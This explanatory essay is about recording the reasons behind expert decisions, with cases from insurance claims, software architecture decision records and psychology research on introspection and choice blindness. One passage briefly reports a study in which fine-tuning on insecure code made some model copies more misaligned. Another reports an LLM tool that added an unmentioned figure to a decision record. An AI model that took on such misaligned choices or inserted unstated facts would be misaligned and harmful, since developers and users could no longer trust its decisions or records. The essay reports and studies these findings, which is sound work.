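# Recording the Reasons Behind Expert Decisions to Train and Supervise AI

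## What a recorded reason is and why AI developers want one

A recorded reason, or rationale, is a statement of why someone made a decision, kept with the decision. Judges write such statements at length, but a loan officer or purchasing manager, like most people at work, enters only the outcome in a system. The reason stays in that person's head or in a conversation that nobody records. For a long time this loss mattered mainly to auditors and whoever took over the job. Companies that build artificial intelligence now pay for reasons too, because they want software that does such work the way an experienced person would, and because somebody has to check that software once it is running.

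### One late claim, four records

In an invented case, a home insurance policy gives customers 60 days to report damage. A customer whose pipe burst files a claim for £1,800 on day 74. She encloses a plumber's invoice, photographs and a letter from the hospital where she was a patient from day 5 to day 52. She has held the policy for eleven years. The claims handler, who has to refer anything over £2,000 to a supervisor, pays the claim.

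The insurer could keep any of four records of this.

| Kind of record | What goes into the file |
| --- | --- |
| Decision alone | Deadline day 60, received day 74. Paid £1,800. |
| Coded reason (picked from a fixed list) | The same entry, plus "Late filing: exceptional circumstances". |
| Free-text reason (in the handler's own words) | The same entry, plus "Customer in hospital for most of the filing period. Damage well documented. Paid as an exception." |
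| Think-aloud transcript (the handler talks while working) | "Day 74, so two weeks late. Hospital letter, okay. Out on day 52, so she did have a week. Hm. Invoice is from the day it burst, photos match. Eighteen hundred, I can sign that myself. Eleven years with us. Yes, I'd pay this." |

A reader who sees only the decision learns that this insurer sometimes pays late claims. The reader can't tell whether the handler noticed the date, because a mistake and a deliberate exception leave the same entry.

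The coded reason makes it unlikely that the decision was a slip, though a busy handler may have clicked the first code on the list. Codes are easy to count, so the insurer can quickly find out how many late claims were approved under "exceptional circumstances" last year and which handlers use that code most, but not what the circumstances were.

Free text gives the reader a fact to check against the hospital letter. It also suggests a rule, that a stay in hospital excuses late filing. But the account is selective, because the handler left out the £2,000 limit and the eight days the customer spent at home before the deadline.

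The transcript shows the order in which the handler took up each cue (a piece of information about a case that may affect the decision) and a moment of doubt that never reached the written note. It does not show whether the eleven years mattered or the handler just read them off the screen. A remark made while working is weak evidence that the cue it mentions had any effect, and any cue the handler considered silently is missing from the transcript.

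### Why past decisions leave the rule open

Even with many past decisions, a program may not be able to work out the rule behind them without the reasons, because many rules can fit the same pattern.

Suppose the handler follows one of two rules for late claims. The illness rule is to pay if illness kept the customer from filing, and the limit rule is to pay if the claim is small enough that no supervisor has to see it. Suppose also that over the past two years every late claimant who had been ill asked for less than £2,000, and every healthy one asked for more. The two rules then give the same answer on every claim in the archive. If a customer who spent all 60 days in hospital now files for £9,000, the insurer pays under the illness rule but not under the limit rule, and nobody can tell from the archive which rule the handler had been following.

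Many different rules can fit the same past decisions. Suppose we describe each late claim by four yes-or-no cues: illness, a sum below the limit, a long-standing customer, and complete papers. There are then 2⁴ = 16 kinds of claim. A rule assigns "pay" or "refuse" to each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. If the archive contains claims of only ten kinds, it fixes ten of the answers and leaves six free, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules fit every past decision. Another thousand claims of the same ten kinds would eliminate none of them. Most of the 64 are silly, and any sensible learner would prefer the simple ones, but the illness rule and the limit rule are both simple, so that preference isn't enough to choose between them.

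People who study human choice often run into this problem. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, gives the example of choices between gambles, where the same pattern of choices may fit an account based on expected value, risk aversion, loss aversion, whatever caught the person's eye, or random noise. Wang argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, should not be credited with explaining human decisions just because they predict them well.

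A stated reason can help distinguish between two rules that otherwise fit the decision equally well. If the handler writes that the customer was in hospital, the illness rule becomes more likely relative to the limit rule, provided the note accurately describes how the handler decided.

### Faithful and plausible, explanation and justification

A faithful reason states what actually produced the decision. A plausible reason is one that readers find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the handler pays nearly every tidy claim under £2,000 because a referral takes an afternoon, and mentions the hospital because an auditor will accept it. The note is then plausible but unfaithful. The faithful reason, "It was under my limit and I wanted it off my desk", would be badly received.

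An auditor cannot tell these situations apart by reading the note more carefully. Wang makes the same point about language models' accounts of people's choices. When readers, even experts, find an account convincing, that is evidence that it is coherent, but it may still be wrong about what led to the decision. People's own accounts are also often selective or made up afterwards. One reply is that models are therefore no worse, but Wang takes this as a reason for caution about both, which seems right. The argument therefore applies almost as well to the handler's note.

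The phrase "what actually produced the decision" could refer to several things. Wang lists some that an account of a decision might describe, including the information a person attended to, the rule they applied, and outside influences such as time pressure. The handler's note could be right about the information and wrong about the rule. Perhaps the handler read the hospital letter with some sympathy but would have paid without it.

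That last possibility shows the difference between explaining the payment and justifying it. Explaining the payment means identifying what caused it, which can be tested by asking whether the handler would have refused if the letter had not been in the file. Justifying it means showing that it was acceptable, which depends on whether the customer was really in hospital, whether the insurer treats that as an excuse, and whether it would do so for the next customer. The hospital stay can justify paying even if the handler never opened the letter.

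So a justification can be worth keeping even if it didn't cause the decision. A supervisor can use it to uphold or reverse the decision, a customer whose claim fails can use it to contest the decision, and a new handler can learn from it which excuses the company accepts. Wang describes a pragmatic view on which a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand, contest or act on a decision, and accepts that use as long as nobody mistakes the rationale for the cause. A rationale can also be convincing without justifying the decision, as when a handler writes a very plausible note based on a forged hospital letter.

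### Training a model and checking an agent

AI developers use recorded reasons for training and checking models, and three terms come up in both. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a trained model to a particular job with a fairly small set of examples. A reward is a score for a model's output, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as opening files, sending messages or approving payments, whereas a chatbot only answers.

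In training, a developer might fine-tune a model on old claims together with the handlers' notes, or reward it for decisions and reasons that experienced handlers endorse. The developer hopes the model will learn the illness rule from the notes, because from the decisions alone it could learn the limit rule instead. If the notes are unfaithful, the model may learn to pay as the handlers paid and to write as they wrote, with no connection between the two.

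How a model generalises can depend on more than the examples it is trained on. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned copies of a language model, saved at different points in its initial training, on the same insecure code. Some copies became measurably more misaligned, meaning more likely to make choices their developers would not want, while others became slightly safer.

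In June 2026, staff at the investment firm Bridgewater described in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* how they tried to get models to sort financial documents as the firm's investors do. One task was to tell whether a news article matters to an investment professional, which investors find trivial but struggle to explain how they do. Given only a bare statement of each of six tasks, leading models of the time averaged about 50% accuracy. The experts then wrote instructions. These explained, for instance, that news of a small company's stock market listing is relevant to finance but doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies, so the models should sort articles into three groups instead of two. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and the best figure for any leading model was 78.2%, short of the 80% the investors wanted.

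The team overcame this by using rewards to fine-tune an openly available model on labels its experts had checked. The model improved from 44.8% to 84.7%. Cheaper labels from non-experts had worked poorly because many were wrong, so the team trained a model on them and sent its experts only the examples where the model's prediction differed from the label.

Read one way, this is a case against collecting reasons at all. Bare labels took a model further than the experts' explanations did, and the team wrote that "the judgments that matter most are often the hardest to articulate". Sarah O'Connor, in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), connects the result with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. But the experts' words did take the models from a coin flip to about three in four, which is a large gain. The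 words were also general instructions, with no reason attached to any particular document, and the team reported no model trained on labels and reasons together. And the test used fresh documents from the same six tasks. It says little about the £9,000 kind of case, where rules that have always agreed part company. (The company that published the result also sells the training service the team used.)

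Recorded reasons can also be used to check an agent's decisions. When an agent pays a late claim of £1,900 to a customer who was ill, comparing the payment with past ones doesn't show which rule the agent followed, because both rules lead to payment. A reviewer who has the handlers' reasons can check whether the agent relied on a ground they accepted, and hold the payment if it didn't. A justification may be enough for this purpose, because what moved the handler years ago hardly matters if the insurer still stands by the stated ground. Some checks need a fuller record, called a decision trace, which also contains the inputs, approvals and exceptions.

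Developers can check a program by running tests, but they have no such test for a piece of financial analysis or advertising copy. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria for good work, according to a feature excerpted by beSpacific. These criteria serve both uses, and they are general reasons not tied to any particular decision.

### What companies were collecting in 2026

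Much of this buying goes through intermediaries. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reported that the San Francisco company Mercor places tens of thousands of doctors, lawyers, social workers and other experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* found that the average rate is $105 an hour, and that a psychiatry expert can earn up to $350 for designing clinical scenarios and judging a model's answers. An anesthesiologist who had worked with Mercor told CBS that the AI was weak at deeper reasoning, "so we are teaching the AI to think like a human expert".

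OpenAI also asked contractors for real work from past or current jobs, including both the original request and the finished product, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which was relaying a WIRED story. These materials leave out the reasoning that led from the request to the product. This gap is a large part of why buyers have turned to company chat archives. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了*, a report on the trade in such archives by the Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026), gives the example of an IT fault. The ticket records only that an employee cannot log in. The engineers' discussion of the cause is in Slack chats, the solution is in an email, and the repair is in the code history.

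Prices for companies' internal records vary widely. In August, Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' emails, chats and documents with a bid of $10 million (Bomey, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, 2026). The lot includes roughly 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, and in mid-November the sale still needed a judge's approval (Novaknown, *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training*, 2026). Data brokers were meanwhile offering companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal files, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It is unclear whether the archives are worth these prices. No company has published a test comparing such data with the alternatives, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarised in October.

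Employers also collect data from their own staff. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that Meta told its American employees in April that it would record their clicks, keystrokes and screens, and that many of them petitioned against it. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes staff under growing pressure to communicate with one another in a form that AI can harvest.

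## How engineers have tried to record the reasons for design decisions

Engineers were trying to record the reasons for their decisions well before AI companies wanted to buy such records. They call the recorded options, arguments and choices behind a design its "design rationale". A design usually outlasts the team that made it, and someone who joins a software project late will eventually find a decision that makes no sense. The programmer Michael Nygard wrote in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) that this person can accept the decision blindly or change it blindly, and that either may do damage. *Crystalline* (2022) cites research showing that developers frequently need help to understand why their predecessors built something as they did.

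### Three ways to write down one choice

*Engineering Decisions in MBSE* (Selmi, Bruel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to write out in each of the main formats. After an aircraft lands, the cabin pressure can still differ from the pressure outside. The doors may then not open, or opening them may cause damage. The aircraft's architect sees two ways to release the pressure. One is to connect a relief mechanism directly to the door's opening mechanism, which gives a reliable mechanical link and keeps the system simple. The other is to extend the existing control system, which makes the controls more complex but saves weight and cost on each door. A performance specialist works out how each option would affect the whole aircraft, and the architect chooses to connect the relief mechanism to the doors.

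Kunz and Rittel's issue-based information system, or IBIS, treats a design as a set of open questions that people argue about. Alkadhi, Laţa and colleagues (2017), in *Rationale in Development Chat Messages*, describe it as the basis of most later formats, and draw five elements from it: issue, alternative, argument for, argument against, and decision. An issue is a problem with no single correct answer, which people have to settle by discussion. The cabin would come out like this:

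- Issue: how should the aircraft release leftover cabin pressure?
- Alternative: through the doors. For: reliable mechanical link, simpler system. Against: heavier and more expensive doors.
- Alternative: through the control system. For: lighter and cheaper doors. Against: more complex controls.
- Decision: through the doors.

This list gives all the arguments but not the reason for the decision. The architect may have cared most about reliability, or the specialist's figures may have shown that the weight saving was too small to matter, and the list is consistent with either explanation.

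Questions-options-criteria (QOC), a later format that builds on IBIS, gives the criteria for judging options the same status as the options. This makes a grid a natural way to lay out the arguments.

| How should the aircraft release leftover cabin pressure? | Reliability | Complexity | Weight and cost per door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the doors | Reliable mechanical link | Lower | Higher |
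| Through the control system | | Higher | Lower |

The empty cell makes it easy to see that nobody in the example mentions how reliable the control system would be, which a reader could miss in a list of pros and cons. But the grid doesn't show how much extra weight the architect would have accepted for a more reliable door. An engineer on the next aircraft and anyone training a model on the record would both want to know that.

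Nygard's own format, the architecture decision record or ADR, is a text file of one or two pages that sits beside a project's code. (Architecture here means the choices that shape a whole software system.) It has a title and four short parts, and nothing in it is specific to software:

> ADR 7: Cabin pressure relief through the doors
>
> Context: After landing, leftover cabin pressure can jam or damage the doors. A mechanical link in the door is reliable and simple. Using the control system would make each door lighter and cheaper.
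>
> Decision: We will connect the pressure relief mechanism to the door's opening mechanism.
>
> Status: Accepted.
>
> Consequences: The system stays simple. Each door weighs and costs more. We now have to decide where to put the vents.

The status starts as "proposed" and becomes "accepted" when the team agrees. If the team later changes its mind, it marks the old record "superseded" and keeps it. Nygard wanted the file to include the bad consequences as well as the good ones. But the template has no separate section for rejected options, and a hurried writer could leave out the control system. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, is stricter and recommends a brief rationale that lists every serious alternative with its pros and cons. It also suggests noting how confident the team is and what changes should make it reconsider.

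### What recording costs, and who pays

In the Airbus-inspired example, nobody used any of these formats. The specialist's evaluation stayed on the specialist's computer, the pros and cons went into the minutes of a meeting, and only the choice reached the shared computer model of the aircraft. An engineer who questions the choice years later has to gather the reasons from people who may have moved to other jobs.

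Preventing this would have taken some of the architect's and the specialist's time, and most of the benefit would have gone to that later engineer. Airbus engineers told Selmi and colleagues that documenting reasons separately is extra work and gets in the way of their main job. Designers asked to fill in a formal scheme have resisted because, according to Alkadhi and colleagues, it is intrusive and they lack the time. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which developers also blamed time and budget, and the lack of a suitable tool.

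One remedy is to ask engineers to write less. Nygard argued that nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date, but that people might do so with short ones. *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) compared Nygard's short template with MADR, a fuller form with room for comparing options. In the study, 33 software engineering students documented two decisions a week apart, using a different template each time. The median score was about 0.8 out of 1 with Nygard's template and 0.7 with MADR.

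Half of that score, however, depended on how fast the students wrote, how often they looked at the instructions and how objective the template seemed to them. Another 35% depended on whether they would recommend it. The rest, which the researchers called comprehension, measured only whether students could find the fields for the decision, its context and its consequences. So the trial measured how well a template suits the writer. Several students thought that MADR explained the reasons better, and a person who has to work with the decision later might prefer it for that.

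Another remedy is to make writing the record useful to the writer. 18F (2021), a software office in the US government, told its teams that writing an ADR while still deciding exposes gaps in their knowledge and may reveal options they had not considered. The article on Fowler's site makes a similar case and suggests that clearer thinking may be more valuable than the record. If that is right, records benefit other people more than their writers partly because the writers start too late. The evidence is mostly testimony from people who like ADRs. A team at IBM that had used ADRs for about two years reported through the Agile Alliance that they are easy to use but take practice to use well.

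*Architecture Decision Records in Practice* (Ahmeti, Linder and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a trial. The researchers interviewed developers at a company that had no proper documentation of its design decisions, introduced ADRs and watched for three months. Teams cooperated better afterwards, and the records helped them pass on knowledge and choose what to document. The records did not solve the problems that came from building a system in many separate parts. The study covered only one company, and three months is too short to learn whether the habit lasts.

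### How much gets recorded

Teams often stop recording their decisions, judging by public software projects. Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023), in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and found that about half of the projects with any ADRs had between one and five. Gupta, Dhar and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, read this as a sign that many teams gave up after a first attempt. That is plausible, but some of these projects may have been too small to need more than five records, and others may have just started. In projects that used ADRs more systematically, two or more people kept them up over a longer period.

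Engineers also write down plenty of their reasoning outside any set format, such as in chat. Alkadhi and colleagues studied all 8,702 chat messages from three student teams that were building mobile apps for companies. Two readers each spent about 13 hours going through the messages. They found elements of design rationale in 752 of them (roughly 9%), mostly questions or proposed alternatives. Only 23% of the 752 contained an argument for something and 18% an argument against, so at most about 300 messages gave a reason.

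Many threads were also incomplete. Teams proposed an alternative for 79% of the issues they raised, the readers could find a decision for about half of those issues, and about half of the decisions came with an argument in their favour, so roughly one issue in five can be followed from the question to a choice with a stated reason. The teams probably discussed the missing parts aloud. One developer wrote, "Probably best if we discuss this in the meeting". Buyers of company chat archives are likely to find similar gaps, though professional teams working remotely may write more down than students who see each other every week.

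The Linux operating system is the best counterexample. Its developers attach a message to every change they submit, and the project urges them to explain why they made the change. Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024), in *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, examined 404 of these messages, written over 17 years, for the component that shuts down a program when a computer runs out of memory, and found a reason in 98.9% of them. This is a high estimate, because they picked a component where they expected good reasons and counted even a bare "fix" or "cleanup" as one. Still, it shows that busy experts will keep giving reasons for years when their community expects it and they submit the reasons in the same message as the work.

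### During the discussion or afterwards

A team that opens an ADR as "proposed" can use it to debate the decision while the question is still open, but most teams don't seem to do this. De Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) examined 5,800 ADRs from 921 projects in *Architecture Decision Records* and found that about 63% had the status "accepted", or an equivalent, from the start. Some of these teams may have discussed the decision elsewhere and filed the record promptly, so the status doesn't prove that anyone wrote from memory, but in either case the record was started after the discussion ended.

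A record written after a decision can still justify it, but is weaker evidence of how the team reached it, because the writer already knows which option won and has little reason to mention the doubts and dead ends. Some real reasons are also awkward to write down. For example, *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) cites research showing that inexperienced engineers very often choose a technology because they have used it before.

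Recording meetings should help. Da Silva and Gama built a system in which a language model lists the decisions in a meeting transcript, then criticises and revises its list. It writes up each decision as an architecture decision record (ADR), with background from the web and from other projects' records. They tried it on five meetings, four of them by student teams. Experienced architects who read the same transcripts listed 23 decisions, and the system's 17 records covered about 18 of these.

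The system made two kinds of mistakes. It sometimes recorded an idea as an accepted decision when the team had only been considering it. It also added facts, such as a statement in the record for an online shooting game that the network should support "5000+ Daily Active Users". Nobody had mentioned that figure in the meeting, and the researchers traced it to a different project's ADR. Students nonetheless judged the records of their own meetings clear and complete in 51 of 55 ratings. A summary can therefore remove the hesitation that a transcript preserves, and even people who were at the meeting may not object.

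### Who reads the records

There is little evidence that anyone goes back to these records. A project's history shows who wrote or changed a file but not who opened it. Nygard reported that all of the six to ten developers who had joined projects with ADRs appreciated the context, but this was after only a few months and at the company promoting the idea. Ahmeti, Linder and colleagues found that the records' location had a "massive influence" on how useful people found them at the company they studied. De Santana Junior and colleagues compared features of ADRs, such as length and how often teams updated them, with measures of a project's quality, and found mostly small correlations.

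A more structured format may not help readers much either. Ernst and Robillard (2023), in *A Study of Documentation for Software Architecture*, gave 65 people either an essay or a structured document about a software system and asked them questions about its design. The format made no significant difference to their answers, which depended most on whether they had seen the system's code before.

Software may use recorded reasons more regularly than people do. *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software* (2025) describes a tool that Dhaouadi and colleagues later built to warn developers when decisions contradict each other. They drew on 774 sentences from the Linux messages, each containing both a decision and a reason. A program that looked for grammatical signs of cause, purpose or manner recognised only 41% of these sentences, because developers often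 give a reason without using a word like "because". The researchers had better results with a language model.

AI coding agents now read ADRs as well. In July 2026 van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, brought together 22 software practitioners and academics. Some of them use ADRs to remind an agent of earlier decisions, which it otherwise forgets between sessions, so a record can be useful as soon as the next session. Several participants also had AI write the records, and the group regarded this as one of the least controversial uses of AI. It removes most of the work that made engineers resist keeping records, but engineers who approve reasons they never had to work out may also lose the clearer thinking that 18F promised them. The participants worried more broadly about what they called cognitive debt, the gradual loss of people's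 understanding of a system when they accept AI-assisted decisions without thinking them through.

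## How well people know the reasons for their own choices

An engineer can write an honest record of a decision and still be wrong about why she made it. People who set up such records usually assume that the writer knows the reason and only has to be persuaded to write it down. Psychologists have argued about that assumption for almost fifty years, and recent evidence is more favorable to it than the early experiments were.

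### Reasons inferred instead of observed

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often cannot observe the mental process that led to a choice. When asked why they chose something, they infer a sensible reason, much as a stranger would, even if it feels to them like looking inward. The reason they give may well be right, because sensible reasons are often the real ones.

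In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason. Position, unlike knit or weave, is not a good reason for liking stockings, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

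Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically had the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third then mentioned the moving cord. Maier had shown some people a useless hint beforehand, by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said that this had helped and the moving cord had not.

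Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also acknowledged that the experiments don't show that people could never report their reasons accurately, for instance if someone coached them to pay attention while deciding.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings study, raises a different objection. It argues that sceptics have faulted introspection for missing the causes of a mental process, when its proper object is the process itself. On this view, a shopper might correctly remember how she compared the pairs without knowing what influenced the comparison. That may be a defence of introspection, but it does little for anyone who wants to use her answer, because a model trained on "the knit was finer"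 would go wrong once the pairs were rearranged.

If people only infer their reasons, outsiders with the same general knowledge should infer them equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job, in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgment of an applicant.

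The researchers compared both sets of answers with the real effects using correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none and a negative figure means the answers tended to be the opposite of the real effects. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers scored 0.94 and the outsiders 0.98. The readers scored −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she seemed and 0.11 for how flexible she seemed, and the outsiders did about as badly. Each correlation rests on group averages for only five details, so these results can't show whether some individual readers knew their own reasons.

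Work comparing deciders' explanations with observers' soon stalled. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) attributed this to the difficulty of separating the influences on what each group says. They thought a more basic problem was that nobody knew what a genuine report of a reason should look like, so there was nothing to compare a doubtful one with. They therefore collected reasons that had to be false.

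### Explaining a choice one did not make

The group had introduced the method a year earlier. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked for the reasons for the choice. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

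People noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Counting everyone who said afterwards that something had been wrong raised the figure to no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". When asked for their reasons, most people explained a choice they had not made, and some pointed to features that only the wrong photograph had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn.

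Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found the false ones as detailed, emotional and confident as the real ones. The 2006 study repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Computer analysis of word counts and meaning found very few differences between 163 explanations of swapped choices and 228 of real ones. These results suggest that invented reasons are hard to spot by their vagueness. They do not show that the real explanations were invented too, since people could make a false reason sound true simply by knowing what true ones sound like.

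Forgetting does not fully explain why people fail to notice changes to their own answers. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate faces from 1 to 10 and then justify some of the ratings, three of which the researchers had shifted by three points. Participants noticed 40.5% of the changes. Later, after learning that some ratings were false, they gave the altered figure in only about 3% of cases and came within a point of their own rating in about 85%. Those who had missed a change did not recall their ratings significantly worse than those who had caught it. The researchers could not rule out that participants had judged the faces afresh, but either way the false rating had rarely replaced their own.

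People may also notice the switch and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people, 41 of whom chose between colour photographs and 23 between women's faces. The experiment used a computer instead of a card trick. The computer showed the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials and left it on the screen for five seconds before the person had to speak, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise.

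With the colour photographs, people objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet. People picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had let pass, and wrongly picked fewer than one other pair each on average, so they were not guessing. With faces, they picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass. But the sheet was a poor test of what they had noticed, because they also failed to pick out nearly half of the face swaps they had objected to during the experiment.

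Participants' pupils were also wider after swaps than after ordinary trials, including swaps that nobody mentioned. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report. An earlier team had seen the same widening and attributed it to mental effort without awareness, but had not asked people afterwards which trials were false.

The evidence is thinnest for the swaps that may have gone unnoticed. In the first experiment, the pupil data for swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later came from only 16 trials from 11 people. The pupils widened slightly, but with so few trials Grassi and colleagues could not tell whether these swaps differed from the others. People may also be slower to doubt a photograph they are holding than a picture on a screen, so the 13% from the original card trick could still reflect more blindness than these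 results do.

Many of the people who said nothing about a wrong picture thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake. Ten people in the first experiment never objected. Nine of them thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had come up with reasons for whatever picture appeared. So people may know their own choices better than the first study suggested, but that doesn't make the explanations they gave any more faithful. A claims handler who finds the wrong decision entered under her name, with an empty box for the reason, might also make up a reason for it.

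These choices also hardly mattered to anyone. People objected more often when they had felt sure of their choice. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. Professionals deciding something they care about may be harder to fool.

### Estimating the weights from the decisions

When researchers swap the photograph a person chose for one they rejected, the person's reasons for choosing the new one must be false. To check a reason for a real choice, researchers need a separate estimate of what influenced the choice. One method is policy capturing, which uses many of a person's decisions to estimate how much weight they gave each cue.

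The usual framework is the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person judges a fact they can't observe directly through cues, as if through a lens. For example, a nurse might use heart rate and temperature to judge whether a patient is about to get worse. Researchers correlate each cue with the patients' outcomes to find how much it should have counted, and with the nurse's judgements to find how much it did count. They also correlate the judgements with the outcomes to find how well the nurse predicts them.

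Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, turn the correlations into relative weights. They take each cue's correlation with the judgements, ignore any minus sign, and divide it by the sum of these figures for all the cues. For the first of three cues:

w₁ = |r₁| / (|r₁| + |r₂| + |r₃|)

Suppose an insurer gives its claims handler eight invented late claims, one for each combination of three yes-or-no cues. The handler scores each claim from 0 (certainly refuse) to 10 (certainly pay).

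| Customer was ill | Claim under £2,000 | Papers complete | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| No | Yes | No | 6 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |

Illness always adds 3 points to the score, a small claim adds 6 and complete papers add 1. Their correlations with the score are 0.44, 0.88 and 0.15, which add up to 1.47, so the relative weight of illness is 0.44 / 1.47, or 0.30. When asked to divide 100 points among the three cues by importance, the handler gives 60 to illness, 10 to the size of the claim and 30 to the papers.

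| Cue | Correlation with score | Estimated weight | Stated weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illness | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Claim under £2,000 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Complete papers | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The cue the handler ranked last had the most influence. The correlation between the last two columns, which measures how well they agree, is −0.5.

The example works because the insurer made up the claims. In the archive imagined at the start, illness and a small claim always went together, so they would have the same correlation with the decisions, and the formula would give them equal weight whichever rule the handler followed. Cues rarely overlap completely in real archives, but the formula always divides weight among cues that tend to occur together.

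Even with well-chosen cases, the weights describe only a pattern in the decisions. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, the plan for a study of doctors, acknowledges that such a model can predict a physician's judgements without necessarily showing what the physician was thinking. Separate weights also describe decisions poorly if the handler follows a conditional rule, such as accepting illness as an excuse only when the papers are complete.

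The weights also depend on the question, so a doctor asked only "what do you look at?" would have no single correct answer to give. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish family doctors judging patients with chronic back pain gave current pain and mobility more weight when judging how severe a case was, and the patient's motivation more weight when judging the risk of future disability. The fitted models accounted for 78% of the variation in the first judgement and 71% in the second.

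An accurate account of someone's reasons doesn't show whether they weigh the right things. Yang and Thompson asked 34 experienced nurses and 63 students to judge 25 cases based on real patients whose outcomes were known. When the cases were presented on paper, the typical participant gave temperature a weight of about 0.15, when the outcomes justified 0.05, and gave too little weight to breathing rate and level of consciousness. A nurse who wrote "high temperature" as her reason could be reporting it accurately and still teach a model to give temperature too much weight.

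Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, combined 31 studies in which judges' accuracy varied widely. Bank loan officers' predictions of bankruptcy correlated 0.51 with outcomes, while insurance managers' predictions of which salesmen would succeed correlated only 0.13. Earlier reviews had found that replacing a judge with a model of how that judge weights the evidence generally makes judgements slightly more accurate, because the model applies the weights the same way every time. Kaufmann and colleagues found a larger gain after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. An employer that wants only consistent decisions might therefore make some progress with fitted weights and no stated reasons.

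### Stated weights and real choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues combined this method with Nisbett and Wilson's comparison to outsiders. They ran five studies with 1,144 members of the American public and then asked experts to guess the results.

In the first three studies, people made 100 choices between two options, each described in a table of nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that questions would follow. Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

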